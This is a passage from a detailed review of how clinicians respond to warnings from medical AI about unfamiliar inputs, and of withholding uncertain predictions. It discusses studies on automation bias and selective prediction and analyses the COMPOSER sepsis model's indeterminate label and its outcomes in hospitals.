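The name of the score could also mislead people. The score measures how familiar the input is, but someone who sees "confidence: 95" will probably think the diagnosis is likely to be right. The interface listed each model as 90% accurate. At that rate, a model would get about 10 of every 100 familiar inputs wrong, and nine or ten of those mistakes would score 90 or more unless the score also happened to detect errors. The larger effect on familiar inputs therefore includes extra trust in some wrong results.

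Participants did learn something about which inputs the models could handle. After each type of data, they looked at five examples and picked the ones they expected to get a high score. The team compared their choices with the correct ones using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of examples on both lists by the number on either. If three examples are correct and someone picks two of them plus a wrong one, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. The averages were 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. This knowledge could help people at home take better photographs, but it wouldn't help a radiologist whose patient has a disease that isn't on the model's list.

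A newer study, *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), has a similar limitation. Nine physicians reviewed AI outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans, with and without information about the model's uncertainty. With that information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have gone straight to the uncertain parts of the outline, which would be an improvement, or they may have checked less. We can't tell which from trust and review time alone. The study also tested an uncertainty estimate, which isn't the same as an OOD warning.

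### Pointing out the oddity, or leaving people to find it

The clearest evidence that a warning can change decisions comes from an experiment on estimating apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 800 members of the public to estimate the sale prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple pricing model. Two of the eight apartments were unusual. Each had one bedroom and three bathrooms, one in 726 square feet and the other in 350, and the model priced both too high.

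The researchers showed half the participants a red message above each strange apartment, pointing out its unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asking them to take it into account. The researchers had invented these apartments, so there was no detector and no real sale price to compare the estimates with. They measured how far each person's estimate was from the model's.

People who saw the message moved further from the inflated price on both apartments, by about a third of a standard deviation (calculated from the reported test statistics). Among people who didn't see the message, those who could see the model's formula corrected the price less than those who couldn't, perhaps because the extra numbers distracted them from the bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind among people who saw the message.

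General information about a model had a quite different effect in *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020). The researchers asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. The advice came from real models, and the researchers picked questions so that half of it was wrong. Some of the wrong advice looked normal, while the rest looked abnormal because the photograph was dark or blurry or the model gave two animals nearly equal, very low probabilities.

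Each participant answered some questions without advice and some with advice alone. On others, they could also watch short videos about the model's design, training data, accuracy and output for that question. On the rest, they had to watch the videos. Nobody received a warning that an image was unfamiliar, but someone who watched the videos could in principle have worked it out. For example, the crowd-counting model was trained on one collection of photographs, and some of the test pictures came from cameras around a plaza in Venice.

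The table shows how often people rejected the models' advice:

| Type of advice | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9.3% | 9.6% |
| Wrong, looked normal | 15.4% | 30.3% |
| Wrong, looked abnormal | 28.4% | 40.6% |

People rejected wrong advice more often when something looked abnormal, but they still followed most of it. After watching any of the four videos, including the one about training data, they followed wrong advice that looked normal significantly more often than without the video. They also followed wrong advice that looked abnormal more often, but those differences could be due to chance. On the crowd questions, people agreed with the model 8 percentage points more often when they had to watch the videos than when they saw only its advice.

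In this study, Suresh and colleagues found that participants were less likely to follow wrong advice about abnormal images than about normal ones, but this wasn't an effect of giving them information about the training data. That information didn't improve accuracy on abnormal images, and people who had it were, if anything, more likely to go along with the model. Radensky and colleagues' summary correctly reports both the lack of improvement in accuracy and the lower likelihood of following wrong advice, but it is easy to misread the second as an effect of the information.

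Clinicians can also miss a model's fault when an explanation shows it to them. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes a study in which researchers gave clinicians deliberately biased models, including one that treated being overweight as a sign of heart failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell from 73.0% without AI to 61.7% with the biased models. Accuracy was still only 63.9% when they also saw an explanation showing that the model had used body fat to make its decision.

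Unlike the videos and explanations, the apartment message appeared only when something was wrong, named the problem and told people to allow for it. Anyone can also see that three bathrooms are too many for a tiny one-bedroom apartment, and can guess that the price should be lower. Most medical warnings would lack this advantage. A radiologist who learns that an X-ray differs from the training data may see nothing odd about it, and doesn't know which way the prediction is likely to be off. It is therefore uncertain whether the benefit carries over to medicine.

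### Warnings that the advice may be wrong

In a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about probable errors, which need not involve unfamiliar inputs. They gave 72 physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and planted serious errors in three of the recommendations.

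Half the physicians also saw two "nudges," ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests and a traffic light for the specific case. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange in between. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90% and the three ratings were 95%, 90% and 70%, the average would be 85% and the light would be red.

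Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the answers for diagnosis, reasoning and next steps. Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence so far that an automatic warning beside AI advice can improve physicians' work. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure, because the same physicians saw both.

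It is also unclear how well the light would work on an unfamiliar case. Another language model may easily detect an error that a researcher planted in a recommendation. But if all three models had little training data on a patient's disease, they could all make the same mistake with high confidence, as the copies in an ensemble can.

Asking physicians to watch for errors without giving them any signal has been less successful. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) gave 20 physicians in Japan 20 cases, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the right diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians had to say for each case whether they thought the right diagnosis was on the list.

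Physicians asked whether the AI's list contained the correct diagnosis were right 61.5% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Their final diagnoses were correct in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for physicians who weren't asked, a difference that could easily be chance. When they judged the list correctly, they reached the right diagnosis 54.5% of the time, which implies only about 21% when they misjudged it. Better judgement of the AI may not be why they did better, because a physician who recognises the disease can both name it and see whether it is on the list. Still, the results suggest that physicians can't easily spot the AI's mistakes unaided, so a sufficiently accurate warning could help.

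Few other studies address the question. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to May 2025, each with at least 30 health professionals. Only two took place in real clinical settings, and only two tested the effect of showing how certain the AI was.

In one of those two, clinicians made better diagnoses when they could see the AI's certainty, but did worse when the AI was very certain. Jackson and colleagues think this may be automation bias. An OOD detector could have a similar effect if clinicians take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

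### Wording and timing

Physicians can easily misunderstand a warning. When Radensky and colleagues flagged a heatmap as unusual, one participant thought the alert meant "some exceptional case where we actually have some brilliant conclusion". The team advises making clear that the flag signals lower reliability. One participant had to read the alert about unfamiliar inputs several times to understand it. Longer versions, with example X-rays from the training data, generally didn't help.

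Including an instruction for the clinician may make a warning more helpful. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians agreed with an AI more often when it gave instructions than when it gave neutral information, and the apartment message also contained an instruction. Radensky and colleagues suggest adding a recommendation to retrain the model on similar data, but that would be more useful to the model's maintainers than to a radiologist who has a patient waiting.

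The detector limits how specific the warning can be. A rule that checks the image's header can produce a message such as "this image is from a Philips machine, and the model was trained mostly on images from other makes", but a clinician can't tell from a Mahalanobis distance of 40 what to look for.

The way a system presents its general error rate may also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 175 students played clinicians looking for an imaginary disease. The researchers labelled the groups "20%-wrong", "80%-correct" and "no-info", and concluded that warning people about errors made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. But such a warning applies equally to every patient, so clinicians can't use it to decide which prediction to doubt.

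People may correct a model better if they have already thought about the case. In an earlier experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had participants price all the apartments before they saw the model. Seeing the model's formula then no longer made people worse at correcting its mistakes. The team thinks this may be because participants had already looked carefully at each apartment and had their own first estimate in front of them.

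However, a clinician who reads every image before seeing the prediction loses any time the AI might have saved. A detector can score an image as soon as it arrives, so a system could show the warning first and the prediction afterwards. Radensky and colleagues and Park and colleagues both showed the warning and prediction together, so neither study tested whether an earlier warning would work better.

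### Experts and beginners

Experience sometimes protects clinicians from bad advice, but not reliably. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. In the 2025 study of dermatologists, the benefit from AI didn't differ significantly between early-career and established doctors. Of the studies that compared gains in performance, nine found that AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

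People also differ in how they respond to signs of uncertainty. In the other study of certainty that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, explanations helped experts when the AI was unsure, but didn't help non-experts. Suresh and colleagues saw a similar tendency on the animal questions. After watching the video about the model's probabilities, participants who were good at mathematics rejected abnormal-looking advice more often, while the others rejected it less often. Most of these differences were not statistically significant.

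A warning to ignore the AI also leaves people to rely on their own skill. Radiologists found far more of the cancers on the Philips mammograms than the program did, so a radiologist who set the program aside would usually be better off. A less experienced reader who could find only 60% alone might do better to keep following the program, which found about 66% even on these unfamiliar images. In the interviews, the non-radiologists were the most enthusiastic about the warning, but they are also likely to be less able to manage without the prediction. For them, "ask a radiologist" may be a better message than "the AI may be wrong".

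### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see too many alerts may start to dismiss them unread, a problem called alert fatigue. Medical software already produces plenty. Gemma Altinger, a researcher at the University of Sydney, says in RheumNow's *Can EMR Treatment Suggestions Improve Decision Making* that doctors get "more and more alerts" during consultations.

None of the experiments with warnings lasted long enough to measure how people's responses to them change over time. Radensky and colleagues' interviews took about 50 minutes, Park and colleagues' survey about 15, and the nudge trial about 75. The warnings were also unusually frequent. In Radensky and colleagues' second experiment, four of the nine X-rays in one set had an alert, and two of the eight apartments had a message. Both apartments really were overpriced, so nobody in that experiment learned to expect false warnings.

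In a hospital, by contrast, most warnings would be false. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, a detector with physician feedback produced 57 warnings, or about one for every 18 scans, and only about one in seven was right. Those correct warnings caught 8 of the 20 unfamiliar scans. If radiologists came to ignore half of all warnings, they would heed only about 4 of those 8.

Reading a warning takes time. Radensky and colleagues asked the eight physicians they interviewed what had slowed them down, and three named at least one of the alerts. The team also asked six of the eight whether they wanted to see a suggestion at all when it was less reliable than usual, and two said no.

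## What happens when the system withholds its prediction?

Clinicians often follow a wrong prediction even when something about it looks odd. Withholding the prediction prevents this, but the clinician then decides alone, so the benefit depends on how well they perform without it. Much of the evidence for withholding comes from simulations that assume clinicians will do as well as they would have if there had been no AI.

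### The reject option

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow about classifiers that may "reject" an input instead of labelling it. The best rule for rejecting comes from comparing two costs. Suppose a wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs d. If the most likely label has probability p, the expected cost of giving that label is 1 − p, so rejecting is cheaper when

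p < 1 − d

If taking up a radiologist's time is a fifth as bad as giving a wrong label, the system should withhold every prediction with a top probability below 0.8. A higher cut-off lowers coverage (the share of cases that get a prediction) and usually makes the remaining predictions more accurate. Researchers now call withholding uncertain predictions selective prediction, or deferral when the case goes to a human.

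The rule works only if p is accurate, and p is often inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. The sarcoma model, for example, confidently labelled unfamiliar tumours. With an OOD detector, the system can also withhold a prediction because the input is unfamiliar. COMPOSER, a sepsis model, does this with a conformal check and marks some patients "indeterminate".

The rule also treats d as a fixed number. In a hospital, the cost of withholding depends on what the clinician does next.

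### What simulations assume

Researchers usually estimate the accuracy of a human–AI team from stored decisions. If the system answers a share c of cases with accuracy a_M, and humans have accuracy a_H on the rest, then

team accuracy = c · a_M + (1 − c) · a_H

The value of a_H comes from people who made their decisions without AI. The formula therefore assumes that a clinician who reads "the model defers to you" decides as they would have without AI.

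*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* (Farzaneh, Ansari and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation of this kind for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. It used 414 chest X-rays that nine physicians had already read. The physicians were right 80.8% of the time on average, and the AI model 84.7%. The model was unsure on 20.8% of the X-rays, giving a probability between 0.357 and 0.643. On those, the physicians were right 69.8% of the time and the model 59.6%.

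If physicians decide the cases the model is unsure about and the model decides the rest, accuracy should rise by 0.208 × (69.8 − 59.6), or about 2 percentage points. In the simulation, this team reached 86.9%. When physicians instead decided first and the model took over the cases they were unsure about, accuracy was 82.4%. Physicians were unsure about 5.6% of the X-rays, so the model rarely took over.

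The 2-point gain over the model alone would disappear if physicians did 10 points worse on the cases handed to them than they had in the stored readings, and a 7-point drop would remove about two-thirds of it. Farzaneh and colleagues acknowledge that their study was hypothetical, and that physicians might have rated their certainty differently if they had known they could pass cases to the model.

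Their system would also decide the other 79% of cases without a physician. In most clinical software, the clinician makes every decision, and withholding a prediction changes only what the clinician sees.

### Telling clinicians that the model defers

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The study used written versions of 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can cause it alone or together, so clinicians made three yes-or-no diagnoses per case. The treatments were antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics (drugs that remove fluid) for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

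An AI model scored each condition from 0 to 100, which gave 135 predictions. The team, not a detector, chose which ones to withhold. They compared the predictions with diagnoses from at least four physicians who had reviewed each patient's records, and picked out 28 as unreliable. About 10% of these were right, compared with 91% of the other 107. The paper's main text describes the selection as hiding every wrong prediction, but the 91% implies that about ten wrong ones were still shown.

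Each clinician judged nine cases, the first three without AI. For the other six, the team randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see only the reliable ones. In place of each unreliable prediction, the second group saw the message "the model **defers** to you". Three of the six cases had at least one unreliable prediction. Before starting, this group had to pick the correct meaning of the message, which was that the model might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition.

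The table shows how clinicians did on the 28 conditions with unreliable predictions. The team published its first results in 2025 and a revised analysis in 2026.

| | No AI | Unreliable prediction shown | Unreliable prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses (2025 analysis) | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct diagnoses (2026 analysis) | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Correct treatment decisions (2026) | 62% | 50% | 55% |
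| Missed treatments (2026) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments (2026) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Unreliable predictions made diagnosis and treatment less accurate. Withholding them restored nearly all of the lost diagnostic accuracy but less of the lost treatment accuracy, although the remaining treatment gap, between 62% and 55%, was not statistically significant.

In the 2025 analysis, clinicians missed 39% of diagnoses without AI and 46% when the system withheld its prediction, a difference that could be due to chance. Missed treatments rose from 31% to 42%, a statistically significant increase. The 2025 abstract reports these changes as increases of 18% and 35%, which are relative to the rates without AI. In absolute terms, the increases are 7 and 11 percentage points. Jabbour and colleagues think that undertreating respiratory failure may be more dangerous than overtreating it.

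There are two reasons for caution about the missed treatments. The team's preregistered main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, which hardly changed when predictions were withheld. Also, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could explain part of any difference from the later cases. That problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two randomly assigned groups, which had almost the same rates of missed treatment (41% and 42%). Withholding bad predictions instead of showing them prevented unneeded treatments but left missed treatments about as common.

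But tiredness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because clinicians did better in the later cases on the 107 conditions with reliable predictions. Their treatment decisions were right 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% when the system withheld the unreliable ones.

Combining the two sets of conditions in their actual proportions, 28 to 107, gives an overall treatment accuracy of about 73% without AI, 75% with every prediction shown and 77% with withholding. Withholding therefore gave the highest overall accuracy in this study, even though the simulations' assumption did not fully hold.

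### Why clinicians might miss more treatments

One explanation is that clinicians take a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient doesn't have the disease. The question at the start was meant to prevent this, but a clinician can pick the right definition from a list and still forget it several cases later. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, provides some indirect support with a study of 60 mammograms in which the AI had missed 14 cancers. In those cases, radiologists without AI had 32% higher sensitivity than radiologists with it. But an unmarked mammogram does mean that the AI found no cancer, whereas a deferral message is meant to be neutral.

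Another explanation is availability bias. The displayed predictions may draw attention away from the hidden one. If a clinician sees a score of 90 for pneumonia and a deferral for heart failure, pneumonia comes to mind more easily and may seem to explain the patient's condition well enough.

A third possibility is that withholding makes cases feel harder, so clinicians hesitate to start treatment. On a scale from 1 to 4, their average difficulty rating was 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with every prediction shown and 1.27 with withholding. These differences are small, and the team did not test them for significance. Harder cases should also lead to more mistakes of both kinds, but unneeded treatments stayed at the same level as without AI. The 2026 version of the paper still reports the ratings but no longer offers this explanation.

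These explanations predict different results, so experiments could separate them:

- **Withhold all three predictions for a patient.** If displayed diagnoses are the distraction, the extra missed treatments should disappear. If clinicians read silence as "no disease", they should remain.
- **Ask clinicians what they think the hidden prediction was.** If silence is the problem, they should mostly guess "unlikely".
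- **Tell clinicians working without AI that a case is difficult.** If they then miss more treatments, a feeling of difficulty is enough to cause the problem.

The existing data could also help test whether attention is the cause. If it is, missed treatments should be most common when one of the displayed diagnoses had a high score. Including some cases without AI at the end of the survey would have shown how much the order mattered.

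Experience with clinical decision support tools may also matter. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used one in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% when the system withheld its prediction, compared with a rise from 35% to 37% among the 78 who had. Perhaps experienced users understand better what a withheld prediction means. But they were also more likely to be older, male and physicians, and the study was too small to test differences between groups like these.

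### All-or-nothing withholding

Bondi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with a simpler task. They asked 198 people online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each person judged 80 photographs, all of which a real selector had chosen to withhold because the model's score fell in an uncertain range. The photographs came with one of four messages:

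| Message | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | Lower on average when people saw the prediction (57.8%) than when they didn't (60.2%) |
| Both | Same comparison as above |

People did best when they knew the model had deferred but didn't see its prediction. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message made them expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. If so, a sense of difficulty helped these participants, though it might have made the clinicians too cautious.

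The predictions did harm because people and the model tended to find the same photographs difficult. When the model was right, most people would have given the same answer anyway, so seeing the prediction raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points. When the model was wrong, people were already close to guessing, and seeing the prediction alone reduced their accuracy to 41.9%.

This overlap also limits what withholding can achieve, because handing a case to a human helps most when the human can correctly judge the cases the model gets wrong. With no prediction in view, people were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right, but only 50.5% of those it got wrong.

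In this experiment, a single yes-or-no prediction was either visible or hidden, so no neighbouring predictions could distract people or make a missing one seem meaningful. Jabbour and colleagues reasonably conclude that results from such tasks don't directly transfer to cases with several diagnoses, but the studies differ in other ways too. The wildlife participants were mostly not experts. They knew the survey was about AI and saw the photographs without any message mixed in with the others, which isn't quite the same as working without AI. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would hold for other data or for people with different expertise, although two wildlife experts who took the same survey also benefited from the deferral message.

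### Does withholding serve patient groups equally?

A selector could learn that a model does badly for one group of patients and hide most of the model's predictions for them. That would protect the group from errors but also deprive it of whatever help the model gives. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) looked for such effects in emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee and from MIMIC-IV-ED, a public collection of records from a Boston hospital.

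They trained models to predict, at triage, whether a patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours and, at discharge, whether the patient would return within 30 days. They then used separate "auditor" models to identify predictions likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hid those. Unlike Jabbour and colleagues' selector, the auditors had no access to the correct answers for the test patients.

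The clinicians were simulated. Their original decisions came from the records, and rules determined when an AI prediction would change them. The simulated clinicians accepted a prediction only if it was visible and the patient was predicted to be worse off than they had thought. They always accepted such a prediction if the patient was elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and accepted it 20% of the time otherwise.

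The table gives the AUROCs, with a range for the three versions of the auditor:

| Task | Model alone | Clinician alone | Every prediction shown | Some predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Vanderbilt | 0.868 | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.881 | 0.804 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Vanderbilt | 0.814 | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.829 | 0.927 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

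Withholding predictions removed much of the model's benefit at triage, where the model was better than the clinicians. At discharge, the clinicians were better, and withholding limited the harm from the model's predictions, mostly by returning the clinicians' performance to roughly its level without AI. In Boston, they would have done better with no AI. For Vanderbilt discharges, one auditor's result matches the clinician's on all three measures in the paper, which suggests that the auditor withheld nearly every prediction that would have changed a decision.

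To measure fairness, Brown and colleagues compared error rates between white and other patients, between those under 50 and those 50 or older, and between men and others. For each pair, the measure is

½ |TPR₁ − TPR₂| + ½ |FPR₁ − FPR₂|

where TPR is the share of patients with the outcome whom the team flags, and FPR is the share without it whom the team flags by mistake. If the team catches 80% of one group and 70% of the other, and wrongly flags 10% and 14%, the gap is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4, or 7 percentage points. A score of 0 means equal error rates.

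With the realistic models, withholding was fairer than showing every prediction in most comparisons. But where clinicians were better than the model, working alone was fairer than at least one form of withholding, or about as fair. The feared harm to particular groups did not appear.

This is only mildly reassuring. The measure compares error rates, so it doesn't directly show whether one group lost more predictions than another. The simulation also builds in a difference between age groups, because its clinicians always follow the AI for elderly patients. And the simulated clinicians never became less worried in response to the AI or to a withheld prediction, so they couldn't make the extra errors that Jabbour and colleagues found in real clinicians. Brown and colleagues note that they didn't study how users interpret a missing prediction, and they worry that people might trust the visible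 predictions too much if they learn that the system hides bad ones.

An OOD detector could affect groups more unevenly than these auditors did, because it reacts directly to how rare a kind of patient was in the training data. In the earlier example of a skin model trained only on pale skin, most patients with darker skin might get no prediction. Withholding predictions may be safer for them than showing bad ones, but the product would still help them less than it helps other patients.

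### From an ideal selector to an OOD detector

None of these four studies used an OOD detector to choose which predictions to withhold. The share of withheld predictions that were wrong was about 90% in Jabbour and colleagues' study, about 40% in Farzaneh and colleagues' simulation, and about 42% for the wildlife selector in ordinary use. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lopez, Shamout and Rudner (2026) studied models that identify clinical conditions from several kinds of data and found that selectors based on uncertainty can also fail in ways that overall scores don't show.

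An OOD detector could do much worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the detector with physician feedback flagged 8 unfamiliar scans and 49 familiar ones. If the model is wrong on every unfamiliar scan and on 6% of familiar ones, flagged or not, withholding all 57 predictions would hide about 11 wrong predictions (19%) and 46 right ones.

Hiding a right prediction has a cost, because right predictions help clinicians. Let q be the share of hidden predictions that are wrong, g the accuracy gained by hiding a wrong one and l the accuracy lost by hiding a right one. Withholding improves accuracy if

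q > l / (g + l)

Jabbour and colleagues' 2026 results give rough values for g and l. Hiding unreliable predictions raised diagnostic accuracy from 53% to 62%, so g is 9 points. Showing reliable ones raised it from 80% to 86%, so hiding them would lower accuracy by about 6 points, which is l. Withholding would then improve diagnostic accuracy overall if more than 6/15, or 40%, of the hidden predictions were wrong. For treatment, g and l are both about 5 points, so the threshold is 50%.

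These estimates come from a single survey and count every mistake equally. They also assume that clinicians do as well when a correct prediction is withheld as they would with no AI, which may be too optimistic. Still, 19% is so far below both thresholds that withholding predictions based on this detector would probably make decisions worse.

Withholding looks better when the detector catches unfamiliar scans reliably and rarely flags familiar ones. A detector that caught all 20 unfamiliar scans and flagged 1% of the familiar ones would withhold about 30 predictions, and about 21 of those (70%) would be wrong. This performance is realistic for scans of the wrong body part, but not yet for diseases that the model has no label for.

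An OOD detector might in some ways suit withholding better than the selectors in these studies. It usually evaluates the whole input, so it would hide all three diagnoses for a patient at once. If the displayed diagnoses distracted clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, hiding them all would remove the distraction.

Inputs that are unfamiliar to the system also aren't necessarily difficult for people, although most of the withheld wildlife photographs were. Radiologists read the Philips mammograms far better than the program did, so they would have lost little by reading those images without it. A rare disease is harder, because the clinician may never have seen it either.

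## Where are such checks used in care, and have patients done better?

Some hospitals and clinics already use software that withholds a result when the input looks unfamiliar or poor. After two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER, a sepsis model with such a check, fewer patients died than expected, but the evidence can't show whether the OOD check contributed. In eye screening, patients have sometimes made unnecessary trips because software rejected poor photographs.

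### How COMPOSER decides whether to give a score

COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of sepsis every hour from 40 items in the hospital record, such as temperature, heart rate and blood tests. Shashikumar and colleagues trained it on patients at the University of California San Diego (UCSD) and built it from three modules:

1. **Weight the measurements.** Older measurements count for less. If staff took a measurement δ hours ago, its weight is 2 × [1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−α²δ/24))], where the model learns a value of α for each variable. With α at its starting value of 1, a new blood test has a weight of 1, a six-hour-old one 0.88 and a day-old one 0.54. The module then compresses all the measurements into a short list of features.
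2. **Check for unfamiliarity.** A conformal test compares these features with two stored sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the p-value is 0.05 or less for both sets, the system labels that hour "indeterminate" and gives no score.
3. **Predict.** If the hour passes the check, a neural network gives a risk score between 0 and 1.

The weighting is meant to account for differences in how often hospitals take measurements. Staff usually measure sicker patients more often, and a model that learned to treat frequent blood tests as a sign of illness could fail at a hospital that tests more or less often.

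Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on more than 6 million patient-hours from UCSD and Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. COMPOSER marked roughly 20% of the hours without sepsis and 8% of the hours with sepsis as indeterminate. Since the check runs every hour, a patient whose data are too sparse one hour may get a score the next. Typically, only about 1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours marked indeterminate.

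These rates are higher than expected from a plain conformal test with this cut-off, which would flag about 5% of familiar cases. COMPOSER flagged at least 13.6% of non-septic hours in every group of patients, including those from the same hospital and years as its training data. One likely reason is that the team chose the stored examples by filtering the training cases by how much data was missing and how wrong the model's prediction was, then kept the combination that gave the best results.

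"Indeterminate" therefore means roughly "unlike the cases this model handles well". Assigning this label is partly OOD detection and partly failure detection, so COMPOSER's results don't test OOD detection alone.

### False alarms at a second hospital

In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER gave 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network with the same inputs (0.043 per patient per hour, compared with 0.296). A 20-bed unit would have fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In Emory's emergency department, COMPOSER's rate was 78% lower (0.038, compared with 0.172).

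Shashikumar and colleagues credit the indeterminate label with this reduction, but the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's first module, so the comparison doesn't isolate the check's effect. The published figures allow a rough test. In intensive care, the share of non-septic hours without a false alarm rose by 23.7 percentage points, from 67.0% to 90.7%, and COMPOSER marked between 24.6% and 27.8% of non-septic hours as indeterminate. The check could explain the whole improvement only if at least 85% of those indeterminate hours would otherwise have produced a false alarm. In the emergency department, the figure is at least 78%. This is possible if missing data and false alarms are closely correlated, but some of the credit probably belongs to the first module's weighting. Running COMPOSER with the check switched off would show how much the check contributes.

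The 86% reduction in false alarms also seems odd. In Emory's intensive care units, 23.0% of the simpler network's alarms were correct, compared with 24.3% of COMPOSER's. If these percentages describe the same alarms as the false-alarm rates, COMPOSER must also have given about 84% fewer correct alarms. That seems unlikely, because it still gave at least one correct warning for 91% of patients with sepsis. The team may have calculated the two measures at different thresholds, in which case the reduction at equal sensitivity could be much smaller.

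Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is "not readily obvious" how users should treat a case labelled indeterminate differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest splitting the label into types, so that the system could, for example, recommend more blood tests when too many measurements are missing. They also suggest counting indeterminate cases every week or month and reviewing the model if the number rises.

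### Deaths before and after COMPOSER

UCSD began using COMPOSER in its two emergency departments in December 2022. When a patient's score passed the threshold, an alert with the main reasons for the score appeared the next time a nurse opened the chart. The nurse could reply that there was no sign of infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would notify a physician immediately.

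Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 adults who had sepsis in the 23 months before this change with 1,152 who had it in the five months after. They used the earlier period to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER, accounting for the season, how busy the departments were, and the patients' age, other illnesses and COVID-19 status.

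| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | Observed with COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all recommended early sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Moved to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The differences between the last two columns are statistically significant, except for moves to intensive care. The 1.9-point difference in mortality corresponds to about 22 deaths avoided in five months.

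More than half of that difference depends on the forecast. Observed mortality was only 0.8 points lower than before COMPOSER, and the other 1.1 points come from a predicted rise in mortality. A rise is plausible, because the new period ran from December to April and patients with sepsis tend to do worse in winter. But the data behind the forecast included only two earlier winters, both during the COVID-19 pandemic. The observed 9.5% is also just below the forecast's 95% range of 9.8% to 13.0%.

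Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two sites, a hospital that serves many patients with few other options for care. The other is a specialist centre that takes the most complex cases. In their editorial on the study, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024) suggest that faster treatment may not have been enough to save patients at the specialist centre, because of their other illnesses. They add that staff may have worked differently because they knew someone was watching the results, and that this effect could wear off.

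The alerts could plausibly have saved lives by speeding up treatment. Nurses said they would notify a physician in response to more than half of the alerts, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical other illnesses, the team's statistical model predicts a wait for antibiotics of 7.7 hours if the nurse chose to notify a physician and 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. But nurses probably notified physicians about the patients who looked most obviously infected, who might have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

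Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the study can't show whether its OOD check helped. The team didn't randomise patients, and every patient in the later period was monitored by the same version of COMPOSER, with the check switched on. Nurses received alerts about high risk, not about unfamiliar data. The check prevented some alerts, because COMPOSER sent none for a patient whose hour was indeterminate.

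The check may have helped indirectly by keeping alerts rare enough for nurses to take seriously. The two departments had about 235 alerts a month, or roughly one for every 35 visits, and nurses closed only 5.9% of them without choosing a reply, a proportion that stayed steady over the five months. But nobody knows how nurses would have responded to the extra alerts from a version without the check. Boussina and colleagues also didn't measure outcomes for patients without sepsis, who should benefit most from a check that prevents false alarms. Some of these patients may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

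### A trial that could isolate the check

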